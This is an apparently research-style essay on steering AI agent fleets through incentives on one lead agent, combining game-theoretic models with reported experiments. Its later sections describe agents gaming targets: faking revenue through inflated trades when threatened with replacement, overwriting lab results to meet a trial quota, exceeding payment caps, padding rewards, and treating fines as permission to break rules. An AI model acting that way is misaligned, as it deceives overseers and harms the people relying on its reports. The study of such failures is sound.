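The control loss rises slightly with the size of the fleet. A minor agent in a small fleet has an extra reason to work, because its effort noticeably changes the average. In a large fleet it leaves more of the work to the others. In the 2022 work, the loss also grows with fleet size when signals are noisy, partly because a principal with full control does better in a larger fleet, where the errors in the minor agents' signals average out.

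In this example, a calculation for an infinite fleet would work very well for 300 agents. To use such calculations more generally, we need to know that the infinite game reliably approximates large finite ones. Laurière explains that it is generally harder to prove that the equilibria of finite games converge to an equilibrium of the infinite game than to prove that an equilibrium of the infinite game is nearly an equilibrium of a large finite one. The 2022 work has results of both kinds.

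The paper proves that if the equilibrium strategies converge as $N$ grows, their limit is an equilibrium of the infinite game. This doesn't guarantee that they converge. A strategy maps signals to actions, and as $N$ grows it might switch between a high and a low action over ever smaller changes in the signal. No deterministic strategy is the limit of such a sequence, but if the players can randomise, a natural limit is to choose the high action half the time, whatever the signal.

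The theorists therefore allow randomised strategies and prove that an approximate equilibrium of the infinite game exists. They assume that costs are bounded and continuous, that ranges of actions are limited, and that each finite game has a suitable plan for the principal to aim at. Randomising is easier to handle here than in a game with a common incentive, because the principal only has to track how one agent randomises, instead of how hundreds do, to apply its rule. In a finite fleet, the principal and the major agent can come arbitrarily close to the best randomised result without randomising, as long as the minor agents may do so.

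In the other direction, an approximate equilibrium of the infinite game is also an approximate equilibrium of any large enough finite game, at least if the minor agents all use the same strategy. The players' possible gains from deviating approach those in the infinite game as $N$ grows. This result doesn't require convex costs, and it would let the principal keep the same rule as agents joined and left the fleet. The theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence, though, so a principal can't use it to check whether 300 agents are enough. The rule may also be randomised, and it needn't be a straight line.

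### Which equilibrium the agents reach

All these results assume an optimistic principal, which expects the agents to reach the equilibrium it likes best. This assumption doesn't matter in the worked example, because the rule there leaves only one equilibrium. The main theorem also holds for a pessimistic principal if every straight-line rule leads to a single equilibrium. The theorists acknowledge that uniqueness requires restrictive assumptions, especially if the agents are only approximately optimal.

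With a single follower, the only difficulty is ties between the follower's best responses. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) studies games in which a leader commits to a strategy, possibly a random one, and one follower responds. In airport security, a standard application, a defender announces how often it will patrol each terminal. The best patrol plan often leaves an attacker indifferent between two targets, one of which is worse for the defender. Earlier work had shown that in almost all such games, the defender can break the tie by adjusting the frequencies slightly, and so get as close as it likes to the optimistic result, in which the attacker chooses the target that is better for the defender.

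Bulinski and colleagues prove that in almost all games, if the leader's best commitment involves randomising, the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. The leader can move away from this tie, but if it stays close, a follower that makes small mistakes can still do a lot of harm. The major agent's strictly convex cost rules out such ties, because it gives the major agent only one best action for any given behaviour by the minor agents.

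With several followers, there can be many equilibria even if nobody is ever indifferent. Li and colleagues give an example in which a leader and two followers each choose 0 or 1, and the leader loses whatever the followers gain. Whichever option the leader picks, the followers have two equilibria, one in which both choose 0 and one in which both choose 1.

| Leader's choice | Leader's payoff if both followers choose 0 | Leader's payoff if both followers choose 1 |
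|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −6 |
| 1 | −2 | −200 |

An optimistic leader chooses 1 and hopes for −2. But the followers then get 100 each if they both choose 1, and only 1 each if they both choose 0, so the leader will almost certainly get −200. A cautious leader chooses 0 and gets at least −6, provided the followers reach an equilibrium.

Software agents may not even reach an exact equilibrium, which can greatly reduce what the leader can guarantee itself. In another example by Li and colleagues, the only exact equilibrium is for both followers to do nothing, which would let the leader get 4. But there are also near-equilibria, in which both followers take enormous actions and neither could gain more than a tiny amount by changing its action. A leader that allows for these can't guarantee itself more than about 1, however small the followers' possible gain is.

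Guo, Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Optimization frameworks and sensitivity analysis of Stackelberg mean-field games*, find similar problems with infinitely many followers. In one example, the followers choose among $n$ locations and do well only if they gather in the same place, so there are at least $n$ equilibria, one for each location. Guo, Hu and Zhang also show that a leader that plans for the worst equilibrium, but has a slightly wrong model of the followers, can suffer a loss that doesn't vanish as the error in the model shrinks. As a remedy, they propose that the leader plan for the worst of a wider range of near-equilibria than its model implies.

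A small change to the imitation example shows how this could affect a fleet with a major agent. Suppose each minor agent has the cost

$$(u_i-\bar u)^2+\lambda(u_i-u_M)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight it puts on matching the major agent. For any positive $\lambda$, however small, the only equilibrium is for all the minor agents to copy the major agent exactly. In theory, the principal's control over the fleet is just as good with $\lambda=0.01$ as with $\lambda=1$.

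If the major agent moves by 10 units and the minor agents stay where they are, each minor agent could reduce its cost by 50 by moving on its own when $\lambda=1$. When $\lambda=0.01$, it could reduce its cost by only about 0.01, because moving away from the other minor agents would add to its cost. Agents that don't notice such small gains might never follow the major agent, even though they do follow it in the model's only equilibrium.

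## How far one agent can move the rest

The minor agents in the imitation examples had no preferred rate, so in equilibrium they copied the major agent exactly. An agent whose own work gives it a preferred rate will move only part of the way toward the major agent's rate, so the principal has to push the major agent further than the principal wants the others to go.

A simple invented example shows how much further. Every agent in a fleet would send 10 requests a minute if it ignored the others, and the principal wants the minor agents to average 8. Each minor agent chooses its rate $x$ to minimise

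$$(x-10)^2+k(x-m)^2,$$

where $m$ is the major agent's rate and $k$ measures how much it hurts a minor agent to be out of step with it. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$x=\frac{10+km}{1+k}=(1-w)\cdot 10+w\,m,\qquad w=\frac{k}{1+k}.$$

Here $w$ is the influence weight. If $k=1$, then $w=0.5$ and a minor agent moves halfway, so the major agent must slow to 6 to bring the average to 8.

The major agent's own cost is $(m-10)^2$. A charge of $8(m-6)$ makes 6 its best rate, for the same reason as in the earlier example. At that rate, the agent pays no charge but bears a cost of 16 credits for running below its preferred rate of 10.

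With $w=0.2$, the major agent would have to stop sending requests. That takes a charge of 20 credits per request, and complying costs the agent 100. With $w=0.1$, it would need a request rate of $-10$, which is impossible. Even if it stopped, the others would slow only to a rate of 9.

In general, to lower the minor agents' average by $D$, the principal needs

$$m=10-\frac{D}{w},\qquad \text{charge per request}=\frac{2D}{w},\qquad \text{major agent's loss}=\frac{D^2}{w^2}.$$

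| Influence weight | Major agent's rate | Charge per request | Major agent's loss | Each minor agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.5 | 5 | 6.25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 16 | 64 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.1 | −10 (impossible) | – | – | – |

(The charge and the minor agent's loss are the same number only because $D=2$.)

Halving the influence weight doubles the distance the major agent has to move and quadruples its loss. Since the major agent can't send fewer than zero requests, the largest reduction the principal can get is $10w$. If 300 agents had equal influence, $w$ would be about 1/300, and the major agent would have to cut its rate by 600.

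The formula probably overestimates how far the major agent can move the others near the limit, because it assumes that $k$ stays the same however far the major agent itself moves. If the major agent's job is to merge code and it stops merging, the others have nothing left to keep pace with and may well go back to 10. An influence weight that the principal estimates from small changes is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a large one.

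The example also assumes that the major agent doesn't care about the minor agents' rates. Suppose instead that its cost is $(m-10)^2+(m-\bar x)^2$, where $\bar x$ is their average rate. At the target, the minor agents are at 8, which gives the major agent an added incentive to raise its rate above 6. The charge needed to keep it at 6 rises from 8 to 12 credits per request, and its loss rises from 16 to 20.

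### Who bears the cost

If the major agent complies, the principal collects nothing from the charge, but the agents still lose credits. At $w=0.5$, each minor agent loses 4 credits because it runs at 8 instead of 10, and another 4 because it differs from the major agent, which runs at 6. The 299 minor agents lose 2,392 credits in total, while the major agent loses 16. Because nobody compensates the minor agents, they have a motive to bribe the major agent to ignore the incentive.

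If the principal could charge every agent separately, a charge of $4(x-8)$ would bring the whole fleet to 8. Because the agents would all match, each would lose only 4 credits, for a total of 1,200. The fleet loses 2,408 credits, about twice as much, when the principal steers through the major agent. In general, a minor agent loses $D^2/w$ when the principal steers through the major agent and $D^2$ when it charges everyone. Since $w$ is less than 1, the fleet always loses more in this example when the principal steers through one agent.

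Steering one agent can still be much cheaper for the principal. If the principal has to compensate whoever it charges, it pays $D^2/w^2$ to one agent or $ND^2$ to a fleet of $N$. Paying one agent is cheaper whenever $w$ is greater than $1/\sqrt N$, which is about 0.06 for 300 agents and 0.01 for 10,000. At $w=0.5$ with 300 agents, the principal pays 16 credits instead of 1,200. But most of that saving comes from leaving the minor agents' losses out of the principal's accounts. A principal that owns the whole fleet and pays for all of its wasted time bears those losses itself, so it would save only on measuring and billing.

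The cost functions above leave out failed requests, so the minor agents might gain overall. The principal presumably wants a lower rate because the service is overloaded. If slowing the fleet to 8 saves each minor agent more than 8 credits' worth of failures, they are all better off. That saving wouldn't change how they respond, because one agent's own rate has almost no effect on the overload.

The principal has to compensate the major agent only if that agent or its owner can leave. An agent that must use the service will comply without compensation, since staying at 10 would cost it 32 credits in charges. If the owner can take the agent elsewhere at no cost, the principal has to offer at least 16 credits, which it can pay as a flat grant while keeping the charge. Paying the agent 8 credits for every request below 10 would also make 6 its best rate, but the principal would then pay 32 credits,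 twice what it needs to.

At $w=0.2$ the grant would have to be 100 credits. That is still less than the 1,200 needed to compensate all 300 agents, but the principal would be paying its most influential agent to do nothing.

### What the minor agents know

Since the minor agents have to predict the major agent's rate, one that hasn't heard about the incentive expects 10 and chooses 10. Suppose that $w=0.5$ and a fraction $f$ of the minor agents know about the incentive. They choose 8 and the rest choose 10, so the average is

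$$8f+10(1-f)=10-2f.$$

If half of them know, the average is 9.

The minor agents have to know about the incentive and believe that it works, because doubt has the same effect as ignorance. An agent that knows about the charge but thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that the major agent will respond to it expects a rate of 8 on average and chooses 9. With quadratic costs, only the expected rate matters to this choice.

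The principal could make up for the minor agents' ignorance by pushing the major agent harder, though telling them is likely to be far cheaper. If only a fraction $f$ of the minor agents know, the influence weight effectively falls from $w$ to $fw$. With $f=0.5$ and $w=0.5$, the major agent has to slow to 2, the charge doubles to 16, and its loss rises from 16 to 64. If fewer than 40 per cent of the minor agents know, the average cannot reach 8.

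The minor agents would also benefit from knowing. At the original target of 6, an agent that expects 10 is off by 4 requests a minute and loses 16 credits, twice as much as an agent that knew.

Partial knowledge weakens the incentive's effect more if the minor agents also try to match one another. Suppose each has an extra cost of $(x-\bar x)^2$ for differing from their average, and those who know about the incentive also know how many don't. If everyone knows, the average is still 8, because the minor agents all choose the same rate and the extra cost disappears. But if only half know, those agents slow only to 8.4 because they also try to stay close to the rest, and the average is 9.2 instead of the 9 it would be without the extra cost.

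Over repeated rounds, the agents could learn from what they see. If the uninformed agents close half the gap between the rate they expect and the rate they observe in each round, they expect 10, then 8, 7 and 6.5, and they choose 10, then 9, 8.5 and 8.25. The principal would have to keep the incentive in place long enough for them to learn.

### Agents that follow the crowd

Some agents may copy what is popular without working out what is best for them, so they don't need to know about an incentive. *Games with Rational and Herding Players* (Vyas, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies very large populations in which a fraction $\alpha$ of the players are rational and choose the best action given what everyone is doing. The rest are herding players, who ignore their own payoffs and choose whichever action is most popular in the whole population.

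Vyas and colleagues prove that when players choose among $n$ actions, herding can change the set of equilibria only if the rational share is at most $1-1/n$. The most popular action always has at least $1/n$ of the population. If herding players make up less than $1/n$ of the population, they can't make an action the most popular one by themselves, so they end up choosing an action that some rational players also choose.

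In one of the paper's examples, customers choose among three products, and product 1 is the best for everyone. If all customers are rational, they all buy product 1. With enough herding customers, there are two more equilibria. The rational customers still buy product 1 in both, but the herding customers all buy product 2 in one and product 3 in the other, because the rest of the herd does. A manufacturer that earns more on product 2 could advertise it heavily at the start and then rely on herding to keep it ahead.

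The paper puts the limit for these extra equilibria at two-thirds of customers being rational, but that seems too high. If 60 per cent of customers are rational and buy product 1, product 1 is the most popular, and by the paper's definition the herding customers would switch to it. The extra equilibria therefore require herding customers to outnumber rational ones.

The paper turns this into a three-level game. A controller creates an initial influence, for example through celebrities, the herding players follow it, and the rational players respond to the herd. In the request-rate example, by contrast, every minor agent is rational and moves in proportion to the major agent. A herd's response is not proportional, because a push too weak to change which action leads has no effect, while a slightly stronger one can move the whole herd. The influence weight is therefore not much use for describing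 a herd, since it would be zero almost everywhere and enormous at the tipping point.

Another of the paper's examples resembles a fleet that shares a service. Players on a shared channel choose a transmission level of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and a player with level $i$ gets $i(1-c)$, where $c$ is the average level. Rational players all choose 1, which jams the channel and leaves them with nothing. The best average payoff is 0.25, when the average level is 1/2. If 20 per cent of the players are rational and the herd has settled on 1/2, the average level is 0.6, so each rational player gets 0.4 and each herding player gets 0.2. The population's average payoff is then 0.24, almost the best possible.

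Herding and rational players both do better than they would if everyone were rational, but the herding players hold back and the rational players get most of the benefit. Vyas and colleagues prove that herding players never do better than rational players in the same equilibrium. If a principal steers a mixed fleet through the agents that copy, the other agents will probably use some of the capacity this frees.

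Herding can also make things worse. On two identical roads, rational drivers split evenly, which minimises the average delay. If most drivers herd, the herd takes one road and the rational minority takes the other. Influencing the herd can't fix this, because it can only change which road is crowded.

The influence-design game assumes that the controller can create any influence it needs, and it leaves out the cost of doing so. For that cost, the paper refers to *Stochastic vaccination game among influencers, leader and public* (Singh and Kavitha, 2023), which models a government that wants to eradicate a disease and offers a group of influencers incentives to get vaccinated within a fixed number of days. As more influencers get vaccinated, the public worries less about side effects and more about missing out. Without the influencers, the disease would persist, because the risk of infection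 falls as more people get vaccinated, until even mild side effects seem worse than that risk.

Singh and Kavitha prove that the government can eradicate the disease with any desired level of certainty, provided the public is sensitive enough to the influencers. When a policy with the lowest incentive cost exists, it relies either on all of the influencers, so that none can leave the job to the others, or on just one, which keeps the government's dependence on them to a minimum. Eradication is most expensive when the public is moderately sensitive, whereas in the request-rate example the major agent's loss falls steadily as $w$ rises. That steady decline may therefore not carry over to influencers who make yes-or-no decisions and watch one another.

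### Which agent to pay

If the principal can choose its major agent but can pay only one, and the candidates have the same costs, it should choose the one with the largest influence weight. If it can pay several, it may do better to spread the effort. Suppose two agents each have a weight of 0.2. The principal could pay one to stop completely, at a loss of 100 credits, or pay both to slow to 5, at a loss of 25 credits each, or 50 in total. The second agent is worth adding if it costs less than 50 credits to monitor.

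When several paid agents have weights $w_1,w_2,\dots$, the cheapest plan slows each in proportion to its weight, and the total loss is $D^2/(w_1^2+w_2^2+\cdots)$. Because the weights are squared, weak agents add little. If the weights are 0.3 and 0.1, paying both agents costs 40 credits, and paying only the stronger one costs 44. Four agents with a weight of 0.1 each could together bring the average to 8 for 100 credits, although none of them could alone.

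Spreading the effort helps because each further reduction costs an agent more than the last. If every reduction of one request cost the same, the principal would get the most for its money by paying only the agent with the largest weight. Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2017), in *Targeting Interventions in Networks*, find the same contrast in a much more general setting, where each person's best action depends on those of their neighbours in a network. A planner with a limited budget changes people's incentives before they act. The planner should spread the budget if each further change to a person's incentive costs more than the last, as in the paper's main model, but should target a single person if the cost is linear.

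That person isn't necessarily the most central one. A common measure, Bonacich centrality, adds up a person's direct and indirect influence, giving less weight to longer chains. It is the right guide for a planner that wants to change the sum of everyone's actions. But the planner in the main model maximises total welfare, which depends on the sum of the squares of the actions, so each person's initial action also matters. A principal that cares about total load is closer to the first kind of planner, for which centrality is the right guide.

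Indirect influence can determine which agent the principal should choose. Suppose the merging agent affects every other agent directly with a weight of 0.2. Another agent affects only ten team leads, with a weight of 0.6, and the rest of the fleet follows the average of the team leads, also with a weight of 0.6. That agent's total influence on the rest is $0.6\times0.6=0.36$. It would have to slow by only 5.6 requests a minute, compared with 10 for the merging agent, and would lose about 31 credits instead of 100. A principal that only counted how many agents react directly to each candidate would choose the merging agent, despite its larger loss.

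The best targets also depend on whether agents want to do more when their neighbours do more (*strategic complements*) or less (*strategic substitutes*). Galeotti and colleagues show that with complements and a large budget, the planner should push all agents in the same direction, in proportion to their eigenvector centrality, which is higher for agents whose neighbours also score highly. With substitutes, the planner should push neighbours in opposite directions, because one agent's extra effort reinforces the other's cutback.

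Agents that share only a crowded service are substitutes, so the influence weight is negative and one agent has very little power. Suppose each of 299 minor agents adds 0.01 requests a minute for every drop of one request a minute in the total load. If the major agent sends 4 fewer requests a minute, the others each add only about 0.01, but together they offset about 3 of the 4. The minor agents' combined response is always smaller than the major agent's change and in the opposite direction, however strongly they react to the load.

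*Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions* (2025) extends this kind of targeting to infinite populations, where a function gives the strength of the link between any two players. A planner again adjusts each player's incentives within a budget to maximise average welfare. Changing one player's incentives has no effect on the rest of an infinite population, so a major agent would have to be added to the model separately.

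## Paying or penalising an AI agent in practice

So far, the major agent has responded to charges because its cost function includes credits. A language model has no bank account and nothing to buy, so an agent might ignore a charge of 8 credits per request. The three-level model works only if the principal's action affects the major agent's cost, and five main actions might do this.

| Lever | Who bears it | How fast it acts | How the measure can improve without the intended behaviour |
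|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in training | Nobody, strictly speaking: training changes the model itself | Slowly, since it takes a new round of training | The model learns whatever scores well, including padding and inaction |
| Score or payout stated in the prompt | The agent, if it responds at all | At once | The agent fakes sales or alters records to hit a target |
| Budget or computing time | The agent, because it can do less | At once | The agent packs the same load into fewer, larger requests |
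| Amount of work routed to the agent | Mostly the firm that earns money from the work | From the next task, though the firm may take longer to respond | The agent favours easy tasks |
| Fees charged to the firm | The firm | With the next bill, or sooner if the agent knows the fee | The firm spreads its requests over several accounts |

### Reward in training

Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever scored well, even if the agent doesn't value anything. It can also target a single agent. In *E³-Orch* (2026), an orchestrator plans the work and other agents carry it out, but training updates only the orchestrator. The orchestrator's reward rises with the quality of the results and the completeness of its plans, and falls with the cost of carrying them out.

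*E³-Orch* closely resembles giving incentives to one agent and letting the rest adjust, except that its other agents stay frozen during training and do what the orchestrator asks, while the minor agents in the three-level model work out what is best for themselves.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained an orchestrator for its Kimi K2.5 model to split work among up to 100 subagents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives the reward as

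$$r_{\text{perf}}+\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}},$$

which adds terms for working in parallel and for finishing to the main term for performance. An orchestrator could presumably collect the parallel term by starting subagents that do nothing useful. Moonshot gradually reduced the two extra terms during training and used a measure that separates real parallel progress from padding.

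A penalty can also fail more simply, because an agent can avoid it by not doing the task. In *RLVP* (2026), a model trained with a penalty but no reward for the outcome learned to do this, and its success rate was zero in every run. A merging agent trained only to avoid exceeding 10 requests a minute might likewise make no requests, leaving the other 299 agents with nothing to build on.

A principal can't retrain the agent every time the load changes. It could instead train the agent once to follow a target that varies with conditions, as the target in the three-level model can. But this training would also change any other agents in the fleet that run on the same AI model.

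### Payouts stated in the prompt

Adding a promise or a threat to an agent's instructions takes seconds. Several groups have tested whether this works, using rewards that were described in the instructions but never given.

Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, solving small sudokus and counting the zeros in a grid. Each model attempted each task 20 times under each set of instructions. The models averaged 68.6 per cent correct when promised a bonus of 50 cents per correct answer, and 68.1 per cent when the instructions ruled out payment. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Some tasks, such as addition, left no room for improvement, but accuracy on sudoku was only about 25 per cent.

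A bonus of 50 cents may be the wrong reward for a language model, so Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for outcomes that each model seemed to prefer. They had seven models choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies, and ranked the outcomes for each model. The rankings correctly predicted about 94 per cent of the choices held back for testing.

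The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. A panel of language models compared the entries without knowing what outcome was promised.

| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
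| Strong appeal to do well against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

Offering models an outcome they preferred had no detectable effect on the quality of their work, even though they could clearly do better when the prompt asked for it. A principal who wants higher quality would do better to ask for it in the prompt than to offer a reward.

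Belotti and colleagues argue that a model has no effort to adjust, because each query sets off a fixed computation. That seems too strong, since a model can write or reason at greater length. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tested five older models and found that threatening them with a loss of money made their answers longer. Promised rewards and threats also raised the models' reported motivation, but didn't reliably improve their performance. Telling a model that its task was meaningless reliably worsened its performance.

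Nahum and colleagues also asked the models to choose between two tasks. Attaching a reward of 1,000 dollars or a threat of punishment to one task made the models substantially more likely to choose it. This result is more relevant to the invented fleet than the ones on quality, because the major agent has to choose a different request rate rather than do better work. Still, picking one of two tasks is much easier than limiting requests for hours while a queue builds up.

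### Targets and false results

Performance targets often have stronger effects, though not always the ones the principal wants. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulated a coffee trade in which six agents ran two farms, two roasting firms and two retailers. When instructed only to maximise profit, none of the tested models traded with the rival roaster or messaged it.

The researchers then gave both roasters a revenue target of 20,000 dollars in 30 days, more than any model had reached without a target, and threatened to replace them if they missed it. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran both firms, they sold coffee back and forth at absurd prices in all three runs. In one run, each firm booked 30,000 dollars of revenue by selling the other 30 kilograms at 1,000 dollars a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. When other models ran the rival firm, Kimi K3.1 Pro joined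 in such trades in all three of its runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in two of three, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model, always refused.

Adding one sentence that either warned of an audit or prohibited fraud ended the inflated trades. The agents then pursued the target by legitimate means, such as selling below cost. Inflated trades also became less common when the researchers changed the accounts to write down overpriced stock. Two Astra agents with a profit target made such trades in all three runs before the change, but in only one of three after it.

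The prompt in the revenue experiment also told the agents that profit didn't matter and that they could choose their own method, so it is hard to tell how much of the misconduct came from the threat of replacement and how much from this apparent permission.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested 12 models in 40 scenarios where an agent could not meet a target honestly. In one, an agent that had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial found only 30, so it overwrote the laboratory results of another 25 to make them appear eligible. The share of runs with deliberate violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 per cent for Grok 4.20, and was at least 25 per cent for nine of the 12 models. Every scenario included a target or a desired result, so these figures don't show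 how often the models would have cheated without one.

Putting more pressure on agents doesn't always get the principal more of what it wants. In *EAIR* (2026), groups of agents handled customer complaints and were allowed to pay a total of up to 40 dollars in compensation a quarter. Stronger pressure to meet service targets raised average payments from about 63 to 72 dollars. The share of runs in which individually permitted payments together exceeded the cap rose from 70 to 86.7 per cent. The service target was met in 7.3 per cent of cases at both levels of pressure. With only 30 runs at each level, the increase in violations could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the added pressure improved the service.

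An agent can game a request target in similar ways. The merging agent could combine every two requests into one large one, which would halve its measured rate without reducing the load on the service much.

### Budgets and routed work

Cutting an agent's computing time affects it whether or not it values money. If the agent is trying to finish its tasks, the principal could reduce its computing time slightly for each request above 10. Developers already limit agents' resources. For example, the orchestrator in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) gives each subagent an execution budget. But a budget fixed in advance only rations resources. To act as an incentive, it must depend on what the agent does, and the agent must know this.

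Giving an agent less computing can also backfire. Sugiura and colleagues compared eight models at their highest and lowest settings for reasoning effort, and six earned less profit at the lowest. At that setting, GPT-6 Astra typed each command separately instead of writing scripts to handle its trades, which almost doubled the number of model calls. A principal that punished a busy agent by cutting its reasoning effort could therefore end up with more requests. The comparison does not show whether an agent would change its behaviour in advance to avoid such a cut.

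Routing more work to an agent rewards its owner if the owner earns money from each task. For the model, more work may not be a reward, and may even be a penalty. In experiments by Nahum and colleagues, models gave low motivation ratings to repetitive tasks, such as counting to a billion, and tended to choose the tasks they rated highly.

Taking work away from the major agent may also reduce its influence over the others. Suppose the merging agent has an influence weight of 0.5 when it merges all the code, and the weight is proportional to its share of the merging. If the principal penalises it by moving half the work elsewhere, the weight falls to 0.25. To bring the others down to 8 requests a minute, the agent would then have to slow to 2 requests a minute instead of 6.

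Routing can help even if no agent changes its behaviour in response, because the principal can give the central job to an agent that already runs at the right rate. This is selection rather than an incentive, and it requires a suitable replacement to be available.

### Charging the firm behind the agent

A firm does care about money, so a fee on the firm fits the theory better than a fee on its agent. Model providers already charge firms this way. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) listed prices of 8 dollars per million input tokens and 40 dollars per million output tokens. At those prices, a request with 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 20 cents, so an agent that sends 14 such requests a minute instead of 10 costs its firm an extra 48 dollars an hour.

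The firm can respond by rate-limiting the agent, rewriting its instructions or switching to another model. The agent doesn't need to understand the fee, but someone at the firm has to notice the bill and act on it. It would be quicker to tell the agent about the fee and let it respond on the firm's behalf.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested this by asking each of 12 models to act as a company's purchasing assistant and recommend a supplier of toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $2,400 more. The instructions mentioned a regulation on certification and, in some versions, a fine for the company. The researchers varied the size of the fine, the chance of an audit, and whether the instructions phrased the regulation as a command, stated it neutrally or called it optional.

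If the assistant simply minimised the company's expected costs, it would buy the cheap cartridges when there was no fine, and larger fines would make it more likely to comply. The results for five of the models were quite different. The table gives the percentage of recommendations that complied:

| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Neutral wording, no fine | Optional, large fine |
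|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 | 68 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 48 | 32 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 | 18 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 19 | 27 |

The small fine was 2,400 dollars and an audit was unlikely, so breaking the rule was cheaper on average. Mentioning this fine cut Gemini's compliance from 100 to 34 per cent, and a large fine with a likely audit restored it to 100. A fine can make a forbidden act seem like something one may pay to do. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result to a study of Israeli day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine.

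The effect is not universal. When the rule was a command, five of the 12 models complied every time, with or without the small fine. (Each figure in the table comes from at most 25 attempts, so modest differences mean little.) Cost doesn't fully explain compliance either. With a large fine of 7,200 dollars, breaking the rule costs more on average than complying whenever the chance of an audit is above one-third, yet Gemini complied only 18 per cent of the time when the instructions called the rule optional.

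Okamoto and colleagues suggest leaving the amount of the fine out of the instructions for models like Gemini. A principal that uses an incentive strategy can't easily do this, because the major agent has to know the fine before it acts. The graded fines that theorists favour may be especially risky, since they are smallest for small deviations. A model that treats a small fine as permission to deviate might ignore an instruction to run at 10 requests a minute once it learns that the fine for running at 10.5 is only 4 credits.

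Examples of enforcement were more effective. With neutral wording and a small fine, telling Grok that another company had been fined raised its compliance from 8 to 92 per cent. But punishing the agent itself may not improve its compliance. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports that one agent in a simulated town received 54 of 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes.

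Deadlines could undo much of this. With the same neutral wording and small fine, an urgent request from an employee cut compliance to 9 per cent or less in all 12 models. A growing queue might have the same effect on a merging agent.

The firm's choice of model may matter more than the wording of the fine. Average compliance across all combinations of wording and fine ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 per cent, depending on the model. A fee large enough to make the firm switch models could therefore work even if its current agent ignores it.

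### A manager for an AI shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is probably the real deployment closest to an agent under pressure from a principal that sets incentives. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. An agent called Claudius, which ran on the Claude model, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers. The shop lost money in the first phase, partly because staff talked Claudius into giving discounts and free items.

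For the second phase, Anthropic added a "CEO" agent called Seymour Cash to put more pressure on Claudius. The CEO had a tool for setting targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report its progress in a chat channel the two agents shared. In one message, the CEO told Claudius that all financial decisions needed CEO approval and banned prices with a margin below 50 per cent.

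After the CEO arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Since a refund gives up the full price and a discount only part of it, the shop may have gained little from the change. If the CEO had been judged on discounts alone, it would have looked very successful.

Claudius often asked the CEO for permission to treat customers leniently. The CEO refused more than 100 of these requests, but approved about eight times as many. An incentive strategy depends on the principal doing what it announced, and an agent has little reason to follow a rule that is waived about eight times out of nine. Anthropic's account also doesn't mention any reward for meeting a target or penalty for missing one.

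Anthropic concluded that the CEO hadn't helped much and might even have been a hindrance. It attributed this to the CEO running on the same underlying model as Claudius and sharing many of its weaknesses. For instance, neither agent saw a problem with a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic also suspects that training the models to be helpful made them act more like a friend who wants to be nice than like a business. If so, a CEO with the same training was poorly suited to refusing requests, as its job required.

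The shop did become more profitable, but Anthropic gives much of the credit to procedures and tools. It told Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic waits. The inventory system now showed what each item cost, so Claudius was less likely to sell at a loss. Claudius could also search the web more thoroughly, keep customer records and collect payment before placing an order. A separate agent took over custom clothing, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

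No one can say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic kept altering the set-up throughout the second phase, moved to newer versions of Claude and improved the prompts. The staff also grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals. The evidence against the CEO is therefore weaker than it looks, and it comes from one lenient manager. A fixed rule in the payment software, such as a block on any sale below cost, would have been a fairer test of whether incentives or constraints from above can work.

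Even a stricter CEO would have tested only part of the three-level model, because the CEO set targets only for Claudius and no population of minor agents adjusted to what Claudius did.

### Lead agents and their teams

Fleets with one prominent agent are now common. *Claude Code Swarms* (2026) describes a feature of Anthropic's programming tool in which a lead agent delegates research, debugging and building to teammates that work in parallel. The Kimi system's orchestrator was trained with up to 100 subagents, and the later K2.6 version supports 300. *SwarmBench* (2026) includes hierarchy in its definition of an agent swarm, with a single orchestrator that plans the task, creates the subagents, coordinates them and combines their results.

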